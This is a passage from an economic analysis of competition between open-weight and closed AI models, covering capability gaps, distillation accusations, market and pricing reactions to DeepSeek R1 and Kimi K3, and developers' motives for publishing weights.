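| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| AISI, long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 |
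| Epoch AI index | Just below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7 |

### Why test scores can flatter a follower

Anyone can download a public test and train a model to do well on it. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and it suspects that their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models trail by about four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones.

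Tuning to public tests is probably only part of the explanation. A model can be excellent at one kind of work and mediocre at another even if nobody tuned it to a test, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the clearest case. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that when K3 came out in July, it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at designing web pages and apps, as judged on Arena.

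A week later, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to break into a simulated company network, an attack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The strongest models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

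So the headline and the government assessment can both be right. A company that wants cheap web design can use a Chinese model instead of the leading one, but a state that wants the best available tool for cyberattacks has no Chinese alternative. The state's case is much closer to the second prize, national advantage.

### Has the gap been shrinking?

Studies disagree on whether open models are catching up. Epoch found that they trailed the frontier by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its figure for early 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the summer of 2026 as a breakout period for open models. For cyberattacks, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open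 models and four to seven months for GLM-5.2. But an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in cyber skills.

Some of this disagreement comes from when researchers measure the gap. It shrinks on the day a strong open model comes out, then grows until the next one. Suppose each new open model is three months behind on release and the next arrives three months later. The gap then grows from three months to six between releases and averages four and a half. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the gap only on days when an open model sets a record, which is when it is smallest, while Epoch averages over every day.

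Whether the gap appears to be shrinking or growing can also depend on the starting date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap at the release of DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap about a month later, when DeepSeek released R1.

The gap has probably stayed between about three and ten months since 2024, with some narrowing in cyber skills but no steady trend overall. The number of followers has more clearly grown. In its November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models that were among the country's best. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi tied for the best open model in April 2026 with 54 points, followed by DeepSeek with 52. All three had released their models in the previous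 week. The leading closed model had 60 points.

A developer can stay the same number of months behind the frontier and still fall further behind in capability, as happened in the growth equations earlier. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 161 in April 2026 to 174 in November, or about 24 points a year, compared with 14 before. At the new pace, a developer six months behind trails by 12 points instead of 7. Epoch sometimes recalculates old scores, which can move them by a few points.

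### Users and revenue

The best model changes every few months, but app store data suggest that customers don't always move to it. A study of seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 found that an assistant lost few users directly to its rivals' launches. The market was growing quickly in those years, so a new product could find users without taking them from an older one, and many people use more than one assistant. The study covered people who install apps, so it is weak evidence about companies that buy AI for their software and can switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code.

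Loyal users limit how much a new leader can win, which is a reason to doubt that W = 1 for the profit prize. They also protect the company that already has the most users, even after a rival builds a better model.

Revenue is much more concentrated than capability. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at more than $65 billion a year, and they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers paid Anthropic for. Z.ai, which makes GLM, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If it doubles again in 2026, Anthropic's revenue will still be about 300 times Z.ai's, although Z.ai's model is roughly six months behind.

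This comparison of Anthropic and Z.ai shows that a small gap in capability can go with an enormous gap in income. It doesn't give Anthropic's share of the market, because OpenAI and Google also sell frontier models, and the company in second place may be doing very well. The two companies also differ in more than capability, since Z.ai charges less and publishes its weights, which lets other firms sell access to its models. Investors seem to expect Z.ai's share to grow. They valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue.

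### Distillation and the dispute about it

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, is one reason the followers stay close. A follower can't collect those answers until the stronger model is on sale, so distillation would tend to keep it a few months behind without helping it much to get ahead. This fits the pattern in the data, but published research, hiring and the followers' own inventions could also produce it.

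In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's work, The Decoder reported. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

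Distillation is common in the industry and no law forbids it as such, but Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. In the same report, an American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one of several.

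Both sides have an interest in how much of the catching up is attributed to distillation. If distillation explains most of it, the United States can protect its lead by controlling access to American models, and Anthropic has a stronger case against its competitors. If it explains little, such controls would achieve less and Chinese companies deserve more credit.

Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks lend some support to the accusations of distillation, according to The Decoder. A plausible explanation is that American companies block many cyber requests in the versions they sell, so a developer who copied those models would collect few good answers on cyberattacks and many on web design. But Moonshot might simply have put less work into cyber skills. Better evidence would come if a leader cut off access to its models. If distillation is the main reason followers keep up, they should then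 fall further behind within one or two model generations.

### Models that nobody outside can use

These rankings compare only models that outsiders can test. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The definition of the frontier used here includes unreleased models, so the real gaps are larger than the published ones unless the followers are holding back as much. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, but outsiders don't know how good they are.

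Leaving out restricted models can understate how far a developer trails the front. In April 2026 Anthropic offered an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of its cyber skills. When CAISI later tested several models on building attacks from known browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The best generally available model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. On this test, including Mythos Preview raises GLM-5.2's distance from the front from 20 percentage points to 36.

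Release dates can also understate a lead. If an American company tests a finished model for three months before selling it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one six months later, as soon as it is ready, the Chinese company is nine months behind in development.

Until a model is released, it matters little for the profit prize, because customers choose among the products on sale. It matters more for national advantage, because a government might get access to a model that the public can't buy. It matters most for a decisive lead. A company whose products are similar to its rivals' can use a much stronger internal model to build the next one, so having several sellers today doesn't rule out one winner later. The relevant comparison, which comes from Bostrom, is between the leader's true head start and the time it needs to pull out of reach, and public test scores measure neither.

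Keeping the best models internal would also make it harder for competitors to distill them, so the gap could widen for years while half a dozen companies remain close together in the public rankings.

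## Observation of AI markets: what followed the DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 releases

In the earlier price example, a free model worth $8 a day cut what the leader could charge from $6 to $2. Two Chinese releases give some idea of whether real markets behave this way. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on January 20, 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. On standard tests, both scored close to the best closed models at the time.

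AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1-preview. DeepSeek said training R1's base model cost $5.6 million; an outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. The $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts doubted DeepSeek's claims.

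K3 was not especially cheap to run. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used more tokens than most models to do the same work. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, reports that one set of tests cost $2,437 to run with K3, which was 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### Share prices around the two releases

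Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, measured price changes during an event window, the few days in which investors probably reacted to the news. R1's window begins four days after its release because prices moved only after people had tried the model and analysts had written about it.

| | R1: January 24–27, 2025 | K3: July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
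| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no data | −35.1% |

He doesn't claim that either release caused these changes, because an event window also includes the effects of everything else that happened on those days. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. In July, investors were also reassessing chip companies as a group, and the war between the United States and Iran had intensified again. Other news may have pushed prices up or down, so the effect of a release could be larger or smaller than the change in the table.

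Because a war affects most of the companies, the differences between them are more informative than the overall falls. In January 2025, Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100. In July 2026, it fell only 1.5 points more and did better than the chip index. Taboga's explanation is that R1 was news about costs. If developers could train and run a frontier model so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips. K3 came with no claim of such low costs, so the news was that customers had one more supplier.

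That supplier competed most directly with other trailing developers. Before K3, Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only open model built to accept images and video. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish good open models, but they have large businesses selling other products. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent fell by about 1%, and Xiaomi's rose, so general bad news about Chinese technology companies probably does not explain Zhipu's 35% fall.

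The price example shows why a trailing developer might suffer most. When the best free model is worth $4 a day, a leader whose model is worth $10 can charge $6, and a weaker company whose model is worth $7 can charge $3. If someone then releases a free model worth $8, the leader can still charge $2, but the weaker company can't charge anything. A developer that publishes a model to hurt the leader may therefore do proportionally more damage to the leader's other rivals.

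The leading AI companies may also have lost value. Contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8% respectively in the K3 window, although these contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may be a poor guide. Alphabet is worth trillions of dollars, so its 6.5% fall was larger in absolute terms than Zhipu's entire value.

K3 is also an imperfect test of openness because investors reacted when Moonshot had scheduled the release of the weights but hadn't yet published them. An equally good closed model at the same price might have had the same effect. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares open and closed releases more directly and finds that long-term bond markets moved in opposite directions after them. One possible reason is that open models let more kinds of companies invest in AI, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

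### Usage on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account. Taboga used OpenRouter's data to estimate how many tokens the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed each week.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
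| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' share fell by almost two-thirds, while their volume grew almost fortyfold. Neither release alone can explain much of the fall in share. A year after R1, the share was still 62%, and the last week in the table began four days after K3 came out, so most of the fall must have happened before K3. A more plausible cause is the combined effect of the strong models that several Chinese developers released in the spring of 2026. Between January and July 2026, the four companies' volume nearly tripled, but everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold.

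A company's share of spending can differ from its share of tokens because prices vary. If the four companies charged six times as much per token as everyone else, 23% of the tokens would bring them about 64% of the spending. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese, but Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, similarly found that customers used closed models for valuable work and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work.

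OpenRouter's data also cover only a small part of the market, just under 1% of this kind of AI use in 2025. They don't include people who pay for a chatbot subscription, companies that buy directly from a developer, or anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. The first two groups are important to the leaders, so leaving them out probably makes the leaders look weaker than they are. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. *Proprietary vs Open AI Models* (2026) describes large companies as still overwhelmingly favoring closed models, whose share of corporate AI spending is rising by some measures.

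### Why customers paid more for closed models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, although open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science.

Nagle and Yue give two different figures for the price gap between open and closed models. In one passage, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones, which makes closed models 6.4 times as expensive. In another, a million tokens cost an average of $1.86 on closed models and $0.23 on open ones, a ratio of 8.1. Taboga and Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, both repeat the inconsistency by giving the gap as "six times" alongside the two prices, which imply eight. Nagle and Yue don't reconcile the figures,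 which may cover slightly different periods. Their revenue data support the lower figure, since closed models earned about six times as much per token.

Performance and price don't explain the customers' choices. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 got far more use. In most comparisons between models with similar prices and scores, open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones. Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons, including the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, but they can't tell from their data which ones are responsible.

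By one estimate, customers worldwide could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were both better and cheaper. This leaves out the cost of switching, which may be why many customers didn't switch. The opposite calculation is more useful for judging how much open models took from the leaders. If open models had disappeared, their users would have had to buy closed ones, and total spending would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%. By that measure, open models had taken very little. However, the calculation assumes that the prices of closed models would have stayed the same, and the leaders might have charged more without open competitors.

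Closed models still cost much more than open ones in 2026. CUNY AI Lab's *Running on Open Weights* lists four closed models at $12 to $30 per million output tokens in July, and four open models at $0.87 to $4.40.

Taboga argues that customers pay for a service that includes more than the model's weights. A company that buys a coding assistant also gets software that lets the model edit files and run programs, fast servers, and a supplier it can hold to a contract. The company may have spent months connecting the assistant to its own systems. A bank or hospital may also need guarantees about where its data go, which downloaded weights can't provide. Some customers still switch. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

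Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Other companies can host K3 because its weights are open, but only if they have enough chips for a model that large. An open release can therefore take customers from the leader only as fast as the companies hosting the model can get the hardware to serve them.

The leaders also collect customers' conversations and corrections, which help them train better models. Distillation could weaken this advantage, but Taboga argues that copying answers may work poorly for long tasks. If a copy has a 1% chance of departing from the original's behavior at each step, the chance of at least one departure over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The copy may then face a situation that the collected answers didn't cover, and it may not have learned how to recover. Taboga considers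 the question unsettled because a distilled model can still do well on tests.

### Losing customers without cutting prices

A new competitor can reduce what a model earns even if the model's price never changes. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, January 2026) proposed that a model's value depends on how it compares with its rivals, so every good release makes the others less valuable. A later version tests this on OpenRouter data up to October 2026.

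The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. Price changes explained almost none of the loss, because sellers rarely changed the price of a model already on sale. In the eight weeks after R1's release, posted prices barely moved, even for models that cost far more than DeepSeek's. Developers released better models at similar prices, so the price of a given level of ability fell by about 71% a year.

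A smaller share of a growing market can still be worth a lot. Among frontier models still on sale after a year, the median model had lost 91% of its share of tokens but only 8% of its revenue, because spending on OpenRouter had grown about twelvefold. That growth was unusually fast. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the median model would have lost 67% to 78% of its revenue.

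Zhang and Zhang also estimate the pressure from open models, measured by how quickly a company with closed models would lose market share to free alternatives if it and its closed rivals all stopped improving. The estimated rate rises from 0.53 to 1.09 log points a year, or from about 41% of the company's share annually to about 66%. It rises because the gap in ability between the best model and the best open one roughly halved on their scale between early 2024 and spring 2026.

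The second figure is calculated from their model of demand and has two weaknesses. The calculation starts from market shares at the end of the period, which already reflect the smaller gap, so it describes the effect of another narrowing of the same size better than the effect of the one that already happened. The "free alternatives" in the data also include free versions of closed models and many small or unidentified models, so their share does not measure open-weight competition alone.

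The January version of the paper also described how one company could take the whole market. A better model attracts more users, whose feedback helps improve it further, and if this effect is strong enough, smaller companies never catch up. The OpenRouter data don't show this happening, since three developers each held more than 5% of paid revenue throughout the year to May 2026. But one of them, Anthropic, earned the most in 106 of the 116 weeks, with between a third and two-thirds of the revenue, and it kept its position by repeatedly replacing its own models.

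### The price cuts of summer 2026

On July 30, 2026, two weeks after K3's release, OpenAI cut the price of its fastest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% and that of its mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, by 20%. Both had been on sale for only about three weeks. The price of a million output tokens fell from $6 to $1.20 on Luna and from $15 to $12 on Terra. OpenAI left the price of its best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged.

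OpenAI said it was passing on savings from running its models more efficiently (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*). *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售* (江, 2026) puts the savings at 20% of the cost of running the models. Savings of that size could explain the whole price cut for Terra but not the one for Luna, from $6 to $1.20. If $1.20 still covers OpenAI's costs after a 20% saving, those costs were at most $1.50 before. OpenAI was therefore earning a large margin on Luna, or it found much bigger savings there, or it now sells Luna at a loss.

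A company might give up a large margin because a competitor forces it to, or because it expects a lower price to bring in many more customers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), which summarizes a report by the American broadcaster CNBC, mentions both competition from Chinese startups, Google and Microsoft and customers who had become more careful about costs. Google had just released three models and said the strongest cost less per task than K3.

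The pattern of the price cuts supports a link to Chinese models. Luna used to cost $6, more than GLM-5.2 at $4.40, and is now much cheaper than GLM-5.2. Terra's output price had matched K3's, and the cut put it $3 below. OpenAI also published a chart comparing Luna's cost and ability with those of several models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But K3 is unlikely to have forced Luna's cut, because K3 cost more than twice Luna's old price. If Chinese prices were responsible, the pressure on Luna came from the cheaper models that were already available.

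Anthropic's response to K3 was less of a price cut than the headlines suggest, because neither of its two moves lowered the price of a model it was already selling. A few days after K3's release, it launched Claude Opus 5, which nearly matched Claude Fable 5 on coding and office work at half the price. That price, $25 per million output tokens, was what Anthropic already charged for Opus 4.8, so customers got a better model for the same money. Liu reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5.

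These reactions only partly match the price example. In that example, a better free model forced the leader to cut the price of its best product. OpenAI instead made its largest cut on its cheapest model, for which open models were the closest substitutes, and kept charging $30 for Sol. A leader that earns its profit mainly from its best model could lose much of the low-priced market and still keep most of that profit.

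### Did investment slow down?

Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 feared that developers would need fewer chips. But Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Taboga attributes this partly to people using more AI because it became cheaper, just as demand for coal once rose when steam engines became more efficient. AI systems also began to use far more tokens for each request. Zhang and Zhang report that the average coding-agent request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October.

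The largest technology companies didn't cut their spending plans either. By February 7, 2025, eleven days after Nvidia's fall, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were planning about $325 billion of capital spending for the year. Goldman Sachs forecast that AI companies would spend more than $500 billion in 2026. Much of this money goes to data centers that can run anyone's model, including DeepSeek's, so a cloud company could spend more even if it expected closed models to become less profitable.

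Research spending is a better measure of whether the leaders were still trying to win. Zhang and Zhang cite Epoch AI figures showing that OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on computing power for research and development in 2025, roughly twice as much as in 2024. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion, nearly three times its 2024 total. If R1 discouraged either company from building better models, other reasons to invest were much stronger.

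Nobody can observe whether spending would have grown even faster without R1. R1 could also have encouraged investment by showing that rivals were closer than the leaders had thought. These chip sales and research budgets predate K3's release, so they don't allow even a before-and-after comparison for that model. Any effect on chip orders may also take time to appear, since companies commit to chips and data centers well in advance.

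## Statements and conduct of AI companies: why they open or close their models

A developer can have at least six reasons to publish a model, and several can apply at once, so a fall in a rival's revenue after the release doesn't show that the developer intended to cause it. The table pairs each reason with conduct that would be evidence for it.

| Motive | Conduct to expect |
|---|---|
| Denying a rival its prize | The developer publishes its best model even if it earns nothing from doing so, and lets anyone sell access to it |
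| Selling a complement | It gives the model away but keeps control of something else it sells, such as chips or cloud services |
| Recruitment and outside help | It publishes methods and code as well as weights, and uses what outsiders contribute |
| Too little computing power | It publishes while it can't serve all its customers, and stops once it can |
| Reputation | It seeks publicity for the release and asks users to credit it |
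| Belief in openness | It keeps publishing after it takes the lead, when closing would pay |

Most conduct is consistent with more than one motive. A developer that lets anyone host its model may want to push down a rival's prices, or it may simply lack the computers to serve its own customers. How a developer responds when its circumstances change is better evidence of its motive. A developer that publishes only because it is short of chips should stop when it has enough, and one that publishes to hurt the leader should stop when it becomes the leader.

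### Meta

Meta was behind OpenAI when it released its first Llama model in February 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals by the time Llama 3 came out in 2024. That July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long case for openness. He wrote that Meta's business isn't selling access to models, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He expected outside programmers to improve the software around Llama. He also didn't want Meta's products to depend on another company's AI the way its phone apps depend on Apple's rules.

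Merck and Meta both wanted to avoid depending on a supplier, which is a mild form of denial because neither company needed the supplier to fail. Merck paid for public gene data that it would otherwise have had to buy from private owners, and Meta wanted to make sure that no AI supplier could charge it a rent.

Meta kept Llama's training data private, and its license required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission to use the model. That requirement makes more sense if Meta wanted to protect its own products from its largest competitors as well as drive down the price of AI. If it had wanted only to lower prices, it would have had no reason to restrict the companies that could bring a free model to the most people.

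A year later, Zuckerberg was less sure and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He may have meant it, but Meta also had a commercial reason not to commit to open releases, because Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring and the company was spending heavily on a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang.

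The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. Fortune (2026) described it as more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold, because only selected partners could connect their own software to it. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and its record since then is mixed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch |
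| August 10 | Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops | Open |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open | Open, with limits on commercial use |
| By October 21 | Muse Wonder | Closed |

Five days after launching Spark 1.2 as a closed model, Meta promised to publish its weights (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). When Spark 1.3 followed in September, the company wouldn't say whether it would open that one too (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In October it released an open-weight version of Spark with 816 billion parameters, and said it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models" (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Yet Meta had just launched a better model, Muse Wonder, and was keeping it closed. Wang cited security and performance (Kitson,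 *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

In a 6,500-word essay published with Glimmer, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. None of these executives has come closer in public to describing denial as a goal. He also asked Washington to remove hurdles for American open models so that they could beat Chinese ones. In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) suggests the simpler explanation that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

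Meta also has a reason not to ruin the leaders. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* notes that Meta has been selling spare computing capacity to Anthropic, because customers want Anthropic's models more than Meta's. If a free Muse model took much of Anthropic's business, Meta could lose a customer.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek had less need than most developers to sell anything because its research was paid for by High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had built earlier. In a July 2024 interview, six months before R1, Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of the disadvantage to how they built and trained models and half to how efficiently they used data. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is a translation of the interview.

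When asked how DeepSeek would protect itself if it published its inventions, Liang said that secrecy gives only temporary protection, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He said the company's advantage was its staff's experience. He added that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that openness earns a company respect. He called openness "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and promised that DeepSeek wouldn't switch to closed models.

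DeepSeek's low prices had set off a price war among Chinese developers two months earlier. Liang said this surprised him, and that DeepSeek had priced slightly above cost. If he was telling the truth, DeepSeek reduced its competitors' income without trying to, so the harm a release does to competitors is poor evidence of the developer's intent.

Liang also said that publishing costs DeepSeek nothing, which can't be quite right. DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under a license that lets companies run them on their own machines for free, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that it earns nothing from companies that do. It earns money from customers who use its servers instead. In February 2025, DeepSeek calculated that a day's use of R1 would bring in $562,027, about six and a half times the cost of running the model. A company with that margin can give away its weights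 and still have a business, although the calculation excludes the cost of research.

A second set of Liang's remarks is more revealing, if it is genuine. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in May 2026, its first money from outside investors, and in July a purported transcript of his meeting with them spread online. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated parts of it, warns that Liang hasn't confirmed it. In the transcript, he tells the investors that he absolutely doesn't believe AI developers can take most of the profit from AI. He argues that there are too many of them and that a competitor can close any gap with time and money. He adds that if progress stopped, DeepSeek could survive by selling access to its models.

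A founder who is raising money usually has a reason to promise large profits, so this statement is more credible than one that would have helped him. It also counts against denial as his motive, because someone who thinks the leader's rent will soon disappear anyway has little reason to pay to destroy it. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended a second round of fundraising days after the remarks went viral. This suggests that DeepSeek took the leak seriously, but it doesn't prove that every sentence of the leaked remarks is authentic.

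DeepSeek keeps its training data private, like most open-weight developers. So far it has kept Liang's promise to publish its models' weights, including those of R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best model. But it has never been the clear leader, so nobody knows whether it would publish a model that no rival could match.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot was closer to the frontier than any other open developer. In the company's own tests, its K3 model scored above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5. TheZvi, in *On Kimi K3*, rated K3 lower, at about six months behind the best closed models overall. Moonshot promised to release the weights on July 27, and by early August Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted*, were counting K3 among China's open models.

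The best-supported explanation for publishing weights is a shortage of computing capacity. Krywko quotes Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, who argues that publishing weights lets a developer use "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and Chan says they talk about this all the time. Moonshot promised to publish its weights before it ran out of capacity and stopped taking subscribers, so running out can't have caused the decision, though the company could easily have seen the shortage coming.

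Publicity would also have been valuable to Moonshot. Taboga mentions reports that, in the days after the release, the company was pursuing a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. Moonshot's earlier license for Kimi K2, published in 2025, also suggests that it wanted recognition. The license required the largest commercial products built on the model to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently, which would not benefit a company that cared only about hurting OpenAI.

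Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, by a researcher who has followed Chinese developers for years, similarly says that these developers first published their models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from programmers around San Francisco, and had no other way to get them. It says their main goal, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, is to build the best AI they can.

K3's modest discount is weak evidence against denial. A spoiler could have cut the price further. But once the weights were public, other hosts were able to undercut Moonshot, so its own price is little evidence of what it wanted to happen to the market. Moonshot didn't answer Krywko's request for comment.

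### OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI was leading the field at the time, so it wasn't publishing because it had fallen behind. The larger model performed about as well as o4-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI already sold. Two days later, the company launched the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed product. It also didn't publish the training data for gpt-oss.

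OpenAI said it wanted people to build on American models that reflected democratic values. It was also responding to competition. Less than two weeks after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. Taboga counts open releases by American laboratories as part of their response to R1.

Once others have published good models, a leader can publish one weaker than its best at little cost. Suppose a leader's best model is worth $10 a day to a customer and the best free model is worth $7, so the leader can charge $3. If the leader publishes a model worth $7.50, it loses only 50 cents a day per customer. A competitor with a closed model worth $7.40 could have charged 40 cents before the release, but now can't charge anything. A release like gpt-oss could therefore be a way to undercut trailing competitors.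 OpenAI hasn't said this was its aim, and a wish to keep programmers from getting used to Chinese models would explain the release just as well.

Nvidia has the clearest complement, because every company that starts running a free model needs hardware, and Nvidia sells most of it. It publishes the Nemotron family of models, along with much of the training data and methods, so it is more open than any of the other four companies. But it doesn't give away its chip designs, and it keeps tight control of CUDA, the software that ties many AI programs to its chips.

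None of Nvidia's models was among the leaders in 2026, but the company profits when the leaders succeed, because Anthropic and OpenAI buy enormous amounts of its computing power, directly or through cloud companies. It would still rather have thousands of customers than a few large ones that can bargain over prices or design their own chips. The State of AI reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in July 2026 that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", a position that suits this interest.

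### Do companies open when they are behind?

If trailing developers have less to lose by publishing their models, they should be the ones that do so, while developers that can win should keep theirs closed. Interconnects' ranking of the leading developers in July 2026, just after K3 appeared, allows a rough test of this prediction.

| Rank | Developer and model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Closed |
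| 2 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed |
| 3 | Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Open (promised) |
| 4 | SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 | Closed |
| 5 | Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | Open |
| 6 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| 7 | Google DeepMind, Gemini Flash 3.5 | Closed |
| 8 | Alibaba, Qwen 3.7 Max | Closed |

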